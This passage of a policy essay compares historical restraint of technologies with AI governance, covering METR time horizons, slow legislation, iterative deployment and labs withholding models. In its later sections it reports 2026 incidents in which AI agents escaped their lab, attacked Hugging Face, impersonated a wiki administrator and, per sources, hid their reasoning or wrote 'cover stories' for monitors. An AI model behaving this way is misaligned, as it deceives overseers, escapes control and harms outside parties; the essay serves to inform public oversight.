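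Researchers have also tried to estimate the harm caused by delay. In *The Economic Power of the Golden Rice Opposition* (2014), Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman calculated that India had lost about 1.4 million years of healthy life over a decade because Golden Rice was delayed. This GM rice contains a source of vitamin A, which many poor children lack. Their estimate depends on the rice having been ready to plant, which Glenn Davis Stone and Dominic Glover disputed in *Disembedding Grain* (2016), pointing to trials in which early versions yielded less than ordinary rice. Opponents certainly caused some delay, and in 2024 a Philippine court withdrew permission to grow Golden Rice after they sued. But breeders' difficulties explain much of the earlier wait, so 1.4 million is probably far too high.

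Many European opponents of GM crops would also reject health as the main standard. They objected to a few companies owning the seeds, or thought it wrong to modify crops genetically, and Harrison finds that their campaign relied more on injustice than on danger. Europeans had plenty of cheap food, so they gave up very little by refusing GM varieties. This is a fair defence of their own choice as consumers, but not of the false safety claims that influenced countries where people were hungry.

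### How much protest changed

Harrison tried to estimate how much protests, including public advocacy as well as demonstrations, influenced several of these outcomes. For each outcome, he estimates how many percentage points the protests added to its probability. An estimate of 20 percentage points could mean that protests raised the chance of a ban from 60% to 80%.

| Outcome | Estimated effect of protest, in percentage points |
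|---|---|
| Stronger British climate targets in 2019 | 40 to 70 |
| End of a Harvard experiment on reflecting sunlight | 30 to 60 |
| Europe's moratorium on GM crops | 30 to 50 |
| President Reagan's turn towards limiting nuclear weapons | 20 to 40 |
| Germany's nuclear phase-out | 10 to 30 |
| First national bans on CFCs | 5 to 25 |
| Tighter international rules on CFCs from 1990 | 1 to 10 |

These are one person's informed guesses. Harrison spent about two to four hours on each case, says he may have missed important history, and discloses that he has taken part in AI protests. He looked for technologies that had been restrained and where protest might have helped. Campaigns that achieved nothing are missing, so we can't use the table to judge how often protests succeed. He set aside Boeing's supersonic airliner, whose funding the US Senate cut in 1971, because technical problems and rising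 costs may have mattered more than its opponents.

Protest can also have a large influence without doing much good. If the estimates are even roughly right, it made much more difference to GM crops, where its benefits are doubtful, than to CFCs, where the outcome was very good. A plausible reason is that governments would soon have restricted CFCs anyway, because the scientific evidence was strong and substitutes were cheap, whereas the evidence that GM crops were dangerous was weak, so a ban depended on protest.

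### What the good results had in common

The table below adds programmes led by small groups of experts or officials. The entries simplify a great deal, and the last column depends on hindsight.

| Technology | Was harm visible and measurable? | Was there a substitute? | Was the remedy specific? | Did rival states compete? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests | Yes, as fallout | Yes, underground tests | Yes | Yes | Much less fallout, but the arms race continued |
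| CFCs | Only from 1985 | Yes | Yes | Hardly | The ozone layer is recovering |
| Cars | Yes | Yes, safer designs | Yes | No | Fewer deaths, though how many is disputed |
| Nuclear power | Only after rare accidents | Yes, but often coal | Often not | Hardly | Probably more deaths in Germany |
| GM crops | No harm found from eating them | Yes, ordinary crops | No, nearly all new crops | Only in trade | Lost benefits of uncertain size |
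| Atomic bomb | Not until its use | No | No | Yes | A working bomb, then an arms race |
| Recombinant DNA | No harm found | Yes, weakened bacteria and sealed laboratories | Yes | Hardly | Research resumed safely |
| American biological weapons | Mostly not | Yes, nuclear weapons | Yes | Yes | The government gave them up |
| Soviet biological weapons | Yes, but officials hid it | Yes, nuclear weapons | Yes, but without inspections | Yes | A secret programme and at least 66 deaths |

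Every case with a clearly good result had a specific remedy and an acceptable substitute. Nuclear power also had a substitute, but it was often more dangerous. Only the Soviet biological weapons programme met both conditions and still went badly, because the treaty gave other countries no way to check whether Moscow was obeying it. By contrast, the superpowers could detect each other's atmospheric nuclear tests from a distance. Rival states could therefore still show restraint when each could see what the other was doing, or when a weapon added little to those they already had.

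The recombinant DNA case went well because regulators relaxed the rules within a few years, as evidence came in and nobody found any harm. Europe kept its restrictions on GM crops for decades after similar evidence had accumulated. Good measurements of harm can help end a precaution as well as justify one, provided that somebody has the authority and the motive to end it.

These conditions distinguish the good results from the bad better than the number of people involved. A small group handled recombinant DNA well, and a large public campaign made cars safer. The Soviet germ-weapons programme and the German nuclear phase-out both caused avoidable deaths. But with nine cases and at least four conditions, somebody could probably find another pattern that fits as well.

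### Where AI fits

Some dangers from AI resemble those of cars. If a public chatbot helps people make weapons, outsiders can demonstrate the fault, the company can add a filter, and ordinary users lose very little. The same is true of a coding agent that breaks into other companies' computers, as OpenAI's did in July 2026. The historical record gives the most reason to expect good results from public pressure in these areas.

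Losing control of a much more capable system is closer to a nuclear accident. It would be rare and possibly enormous, and nobody can calculate its probability from past cases. There is also no agreed remedy. Harrison observed in 2023 that frontier models, unlike CFCs, have no obvious substitute. Last year's model may be an adequate substitute for most customers, but not for a developer trying to stay ahead of its competitors or a government trying to stay ahead of China.

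The public also lacks an independent measure of that danger. Volunteers in St. Louis could collect teeth without the AEC's permission, and chemists could detect banned CFCs without entering the factory. The perplexity figures OpenAI and Anthropic have discussed come from the companies themselves and measure capability, not danger. Embedded evaluators can see more, but they depend on a company to give them access.

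The test ban suggests how a popular rule could fail. Governments banned the tests that people could detect, and the nuclear powers moved their testing underground. A law that restricted only the release of powerful models might similarly encourage labs to keep using them internally, where fewer outsiders could examine them. The public would see fewer frightening products and might lose interest, as it did with weapons testing after 1963.

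### Why remembered cases are a biased sample

People remember technologies that caused an accident or a long argument. They rarely hear of a dangerous product that an engineer cancelled after a colleague privately raised concerns, or of a public alarm that died out after a few weeks because it was plainly wrong. The first omission makes small groups look worse than they are, and the second does the same for the public.

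The harm done by too much caution is also easier to forget. Newspapers could name the crew of the *Lucky Dragon*, but nobody can identify the Germans who died because a coal plant ran for longer. Researchers can only estimate their number by comparing two runs of a computer model, and the same is true of the people whom safety rules saved. Which cases seem important to a writer therefore depends partly on which kind of victim the writer has looked for.

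Even lists of false alarms are open to dispute. In a 2013 report for the European Environment Agency, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner reviewed 88 cases that critics had described as unnecessary regulation or alarm. They found only four in which regulators had acted against a danger that turned out not to exist. Many of the others involved real risks, unsettled evidence or warnings that had never led to regulation. This suggests that most scares are not groundless. But the sample came from critics' complaints, and Hansen and Tickner assessed whether each danger was real, not whether the response did more good than harm. By their standard, Germany's nuclear phase-out could count as a response to a real danger, since nuclear accidents do happen, even if it caused more deaths than it prevented.

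These cases are also a limited guide to AI because every technology in the table left survivors who could count the dead, argue about the cause and change the rules. If a technology had killed everyone, nobody would be left to record it, so we can't use a history of recoverable mistakes to estimate how likely an unrecoverable one is.

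## Whether public understanding can keep up

The public had years to learn about fallout, CFCs and car safety, and could still change the rules afterwards. With AI, the most important decisions may come sooner, such as whether to let AI systems design their successors and how much control to give them over the economy or the army. If people understand the danger only after those decisions are made, they may be unable to reverse them.

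### AI's speed and the law's

METR tracks AI progress by time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. It measures length by timing skilled people on the tasks, which are mostly in software. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that time horizons double about every 3.6 months, or grow roughly tenfold a year. The best time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models were reaching up to 27 hours on newer and harder tasks.

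New York's RAISE Act shows how slowly the law can respond to advances in AI. According to PolicyRisk's timeline, both chambers passed the bill on 12 June 2025, but it did not reach the governor until 9 December. She signed it ten days later, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, almost 19 months after the vote. At METR's rate, the length of tasks AI can complete grows 36-fold in that time, including a threefold increase in the six months before the governor received the bill.

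The legislature had already passed the bill, so slow public learning did not cause this delay. Developers used some of the time to lobby. Andrews, writing for the privacy association IAPP, reports that after pressure from the technology industry, the signed version required less of developers than the one the legislature had passed.

The next table applies METR's current rate to the RAISE Act and to some older responses.

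| From | To | Time taken | Growth in AI task length over the same time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's admission about Hugging Face, July 2026 | White House accord, September 2026 | 10 weeks | 1.6-fold |
| Exxon Valdez oil spill, March 1989 | Oil Pollution Act, August 1990 | 17 months | 25-fold |
| Passage of the RAISE Act, June 2025 | Its entry into force, January 2027 | Almost 19 months | 36-fold |
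| Report of the ozone hole, May 1985 | Montreal Protocol, September 1987 | 28 months | 220-fold |
| Castle Bravo, March 1954 | Test ban treaty, August 1963 | 9 years 5 months | Too large to mean anything |
| First warning about CFCs, June 1974 | Montreal Protocol, September 1987 | 13 years 3 months | Too large to mean anything |

In the last two rows, the multiples would be about 3 billion and 20 trillion. These are not forecasts, but they suggest that if the public took as long to respond to AI, it would be debating systems that had long since disappeared. The result also depends on which response one counts. The United States banned most CFC aerosols about four years after the first warning, well before the treaty, but even four years would mean a 10,000-fold increase.

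### What the calculation leaves out

Task length measures how difficult a task is, not how dangerous a model is. METR warns in the FAQ on *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that a model with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do a professional's daily work. This is because the tasks are self-contained, a computer can usually mark the answers, and the human times are closer to a new hire's than to those of someone who knows the project. How much harm a model can do also depends on its goals, its safeguards and what its users connect it to, so a weak model with a company's passwords could do more damage than a strong one without internet access.

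Progress has also been slower on work that is hard to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR did rate the newest models' designs "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, likewise found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where labs can check answers automatically, which makes training easier.

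Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared benchmark trends with what OpenAI and Google have disclosed about AI's performance on their own staff's work. The trends implied that AI could complete, at an 80% success rate, tasks 33 times as long as OpenAI's data supported and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam had to convert scores from a different index to make the comparison, and critics reply that some of the real tasks may have been impossible, but the difference is still too large to ignore. This gap doesn't mean that progress on real work is slow. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) that in October its agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

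The tenfold growth rate seems fairly reliable for METR's own tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. A 10% error in the 3.6-month doubling time would put yearly growth between 8-fold and 13-fold. The horizons themselves were much less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) also found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, so equal multiples don't represent equal progress.

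Nobody knows how long the trend will last. The forum essay *METR Time Horizons* noted that annual growth had risen from about threefold before 2024 to tenfold, and predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) took up a large share of computing budgets. Growth had not slowed by METR's November update.

Specialists have trouble keeping up too. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, guessed that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, a new model reached roughly 12 hours, and in March she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecast already felt much too conservative (Cotra, 2026). The 27 hours measured in November was close to her original guess, although METR had changed the tasks in between. If a professional forecaster can change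 her view this much in two months, we can't expect voters to have settled views.

METR's measurement tools also fell behind. In May 2026, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and it didn't publish results from longer tasks until November, nearly two doublings later. Häggström's *The situation we are in* quotes a statement, apparently from inside METR, that describes the organisation as "woefully under-resourced" and struggling to build benchmarks fast enough.

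The public doesn't need to learn nearly this fast, though. Someone can sensibly support brake inspections without following developments in engine design. Similarly, most of what a voter needs to know about AI changes slowly. For example, a lab can use a dangerous model without releasing it, and the company selling a model also judges whether it is safe. Both were as true in June 2025 as they are now.

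Technical details written into law go out of date. California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, for example, already misses some leading models. If an agency could revise such thresholds, the public would have to win the argument for a regulator only once. AI's rapid progress is therefore a better argument against fixed technical rules than against public involvement.

### Release as a way of informing people

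People might learn faster if they could use each new generation of AI as it arrived, a policy known as iterative deployment. Altman made this case for OpenAI in *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023), arguing that a gradual transition to AGI would be better than a sudden one. People could experience the benefits and drawbacks themselves, the economy could adapt, and governments would have time to regulate. Society could decide what it wanted while the stakes were still fairly low. OpenAI would also learn from its mistakes, not all of which it could predict in a laboratory.

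Altman expected that releasing AI systems might not always be right. He wrote that OpenAI would significantly change its plans if release began to do more harm than good, by helping malicious people or speeding up an unsafe race.

Ilya Sutskever took the opposite course when he left OpenAI and co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024. The company promised a "straight shot" to superintelligence, which, according to the Marketing AI Institute, implied years of secret work followed by the release of a finished, safe product. The company had raised $3 billion by November 2025 and had no product to maintain, so it could use most of its computing power for research.

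That month Sutskever explained the plan's appeal in an interview with Patel. He said that companies selling AI have to take part in a "rat race" that forces them into difficult trade-offs, and that it would be nice to come out only when ready. But when asked whether the straight shot was still the plan, he answered "Maybe". One reason was practical, that superintelligence might take a long time. The other had changed his mind over the previous year. He said people can't imagine future AI because it is so unlike anything they have seen, and he thought this was true even of most people who work on AI. He said that reading an essay about a powerful system has nothing like the effect of watching one work, and that "you've got to be showing the thing".

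He also said that any plan, including the straight shot, would involve gradual release, and that companies differed only in what they released first. He expected even a superintelligence to start like a bright 15-year-old who would have to learn each job by doing it. The two plans are therefore more similar than they sound, though a first release that is already superintelligent would leave people very little time to prepare.

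Patel also argued that aeroplanes and the Linux operating system became safer mainly because people used them, noticed failures and corrected them, not because designers thought hard about safety beforehand. This argument is convincing for faults that users can see and survive, but much less so for an AI that behaves well until it has enough power to stop anyone correcting it.

Sutskever predicted that once AI looked powerful, rival companies would cooperate on safety, governments and the public would want to act, and AI companies would become "much more paranoid". By the end of 2026 much of this had happened. But the labs were alarmed partly by models that only they had seen. Mills reports that unreleased models carried out some of the industry's most shocking incidents, including the attack on Hugging Face.

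Continued releases may not keep teaching the public about AI. In Pew's polls, public concern rose sharply around the time ChatGPT came out, then barely changed for three years while companies released stronger models. Pew's question measures feelings, so people may have learned a great deal without changing their answer. But most chatbot users see a polite assistant with its safeguards on, which reveals little about what a large group of AI agents might do inside a lab.

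Releasing a model also intensifies competition, as when ChatGPT's release pushed Google to respond. It funds the next model and gives competitors a product to study and copy. Iterative deployment may therefore give people less time to adapt than intended.

Frequent exposure can also make people used to a risk. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan described how this happened at NASA. Engineers found that hot gas was damaging the rubber seals in the space shuttle's boosters, but each flight returned safely, so they came to accept the damage. In January 1986 a seal failed and seven astronauts died. These engineers were experts who examined the seals after every flight, so the problem affects small groups at least as much as the public. According to the statement Häggström quotes, AI models "regularly violate user intent". A lab whose staff see this every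 week, usually without serious harm, could come to accept it as NASA's engineers accepted the damaged seals.

### If the strongest models stay inside the labs

Iterative deployment can inform people about the best models only if companies release them. Mills's report of 24 November 2026 suggests that companies may stop doing so. Her sources said that researchers have no technical way to control the most advanced models, some of which have hidden their reasoning or written a "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Some employees think the problem is fixable. Others want companies to stop training new models entirely, and several fear that executives will put profit first.

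OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and added that the company's responsibility begins in training. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow for more security. In their replies, neither company ruled out keeping its best models in-house.

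Many researchers had expected this before the incidents of 2026. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from leading labs, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025, and asked whether labs would release models that could meaningfully speed up AI research. Of the 20 who clearly addressed the question, half expected labs to keep such models internal, four expected public release, and the rest thought it would depend on the company or the government. By a broader count, 17 of the 25 expected companies or governments to reserve advanced models increasingly for themselves.

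The sample is small, and only 25 of the 182 people invited agreed to take part. The reasons they gave are more useful than the percentages:

| Reason | Interviews in which it came up |
|---|---|
| **For keeping models internal** | |
| Release would help competitors | 12 |
| Computing power is worth more for the lab's own research | 10 |
| Others might copy or misuse the model | 6 |
| **For public release** | |
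| Labs need revenue and investors | 10 |
| Governments would step in to stop labs keeping such models to themselves | 7 |

One participant suggested that $100,000 of computing power might do research worth $1 million in salaries, so a lab would lose money by renting it to customers. Another expected labs to train a large model, keep it, and sell cheaper ones trained on its answers. Most of the reasons for secrecy were commercial, whereas the debate Mills describes is about safety. A lab could therefore withhold a model because that was profitable and tell the public it was being careful, and outsiders couldn't know its real reason without seeing the evidence.

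Keeping a model internal greatly reduces some dangers. Criminals can't ask it for help with a virus or a cyberattack, and competitors can't train their own models on its answers. If a model could design a pandemic, hardly anybody would want it sold just to educate the public. But keeping a model internal does much less to prevent loss of control, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face showed.

The public would also lose its best measure of progress. METR's trend covers public models, and METR warns against treating it as a complete record of the most capable ones. If labs stopped releasing their best models, the trend would appear to flatten even if their internal progress was accelerating. Politicians could then conclude that the danger had passed while it was still growing.

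Kokotajlo guesses that labs announce new capabilities three to nine months late. If so, at the rate of progress METR measured, internal models could complete tasks 1.8 to 5.7 times as long as public models can. If a lab kept improving its models but released nothing further, the gap would widen tenfold in a year. Patel proposes barring labs from using unreleased models to build successors, which would limit the gap but force labs to release models that might be dangerous.

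Labs can give the public much of the missing information without releasing the models, by publishing test results, reporting incidents and demonstrating what a model can do. This would meet much of Sutskever's demand to show people the AI. Mills's sources also suggest that companies could offer access through specialised products for businesses and scientists. These substitutes are weaker than public use because the lab chooses the demonstrations and the customers, but they are clearly better than release when a model could cause mass casualties.

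Outside researchers need to see the evidence about risk as well as demonstrations. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that the science of loss of control is too immature for evaluators simply to certify that a lab is safe. For example, labs publish alignment scores, but it is hard to tell whether training merely taught the models to do well on those tests. Cotra wants the evidence made public so that the field can develop standards instead of relying on private judgement. METR's study of Anthropic supports her argument. Much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. More experts could have helped to interpret it.

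### Whether a warning event could replace slow learning

A warning event, a visible accident or incident that draws attention to a risk before a catastrophe, might teach people in a week what years of reports had not. Several happened in 2026, but the public heard about them late. According to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026), OpenAI's escaped agents began large waves of activity on the internet in June, but the public heard nothing from the company until late July and did not learn how serious the matter was until August.

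In another incident, OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board to work together on tasks. On 26 May, one agent impersonated the site's administrator by replacing a letter in the administrator's name with an almost identical Cyrillic one. Moody (2026) writes in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* that OpenAI seems to have known about the incident for many months before it became public in September. The length of tasks AI can complete roughly doubled between the impersonation and the time the public learned of it.

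Once the news was out, institutions moved quickly by their usual standards. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic slowed some of their reinforcement learning to improve safety, and the White House had its accord within ten weeks. In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, METR's president, Painter (2026), told senators that policymakers needed reliable facts about what AI systems had done. He testified on 30 September, the day after the U.S. president and the companies signed the accord. Public opinion on the pace of AI hardly changed. The summer's events taught officials and developers a lot, but everyone else still had to learn slowly.

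A warning may not come in time. A weak model that misbehaves is likely to get caught, but a more capable one may hide its misbehaviour until nobody can stop it. One researcher told Mills that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully". The most useful warnings may therefore come from moderately capable models, and the public could miss them if developers don't release those models.

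Public understanding of AI depends partly on what labs disclose. Suppose that serious incidents happen at random, twice a year on average, and outsiders learn of half of them. The chance that the public hears of none in 18 months is e^(−1.5), or 22%. If labs had to report every incident, the chance would fall to e^(−3), or 5%. The incident rate is invented, but the same reasoning holds for any rate.

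Aviation shows that near misses can help prevent accidents if the right people hear about them. In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early while approaching Dulles airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had almost made the same mistake on the same approach. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA. In 1976 the government opened a confidential reporting system, run by NASA, so that pilots everywhere could learn from such cases. METR has proposed that AI companies log all their agent incidents, which would do something similar.

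Governments can also prepare for disasters that have not happened. Carpenter (2026) points out in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes doing the same for the most severe AI risks. Nobody can calculate how likely an AI disaster is, but insurers can still estimate the cost of a particular scenario, such as agents disabling several hospitals at once. A large figure from an insurer might persuade a finance minister who would ignore a campaigner's warning. It would probably do less to persuade voters, who would have to imagine the scenario first.

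If a serious AI accident happens, a frightened government may act very fast, and the quality of its response will depend heavily on the plans it already has. When President Roosevelt took office in March 1933, Americans were rushing to withdraw their savings. He closed every bank in the country, and Congress passed an emergency banking law in a single day, before most members had read it. The law worked well partly because officials from the previous administration had already drafted much of the plan. Sound banks began to reopen within days, and depositors brought back much of their cash within weeks.

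A hurried law can also do lasting harm. President Bush signed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The government later used it to secretly collect records of millions of Americans' phone calls. In 2014 an official oversight board reported that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015, two years after Edward Snowden, a government contractor, leaked its existence.

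After an AI disaster, a hurried government might ban harmless public chatbots and leave internal models alone, or take over the labs and race in secret against China. The ban would be easy to lift, but a secret state project would be much harder to undo because few outsiders would know enough to say it was a mistake.
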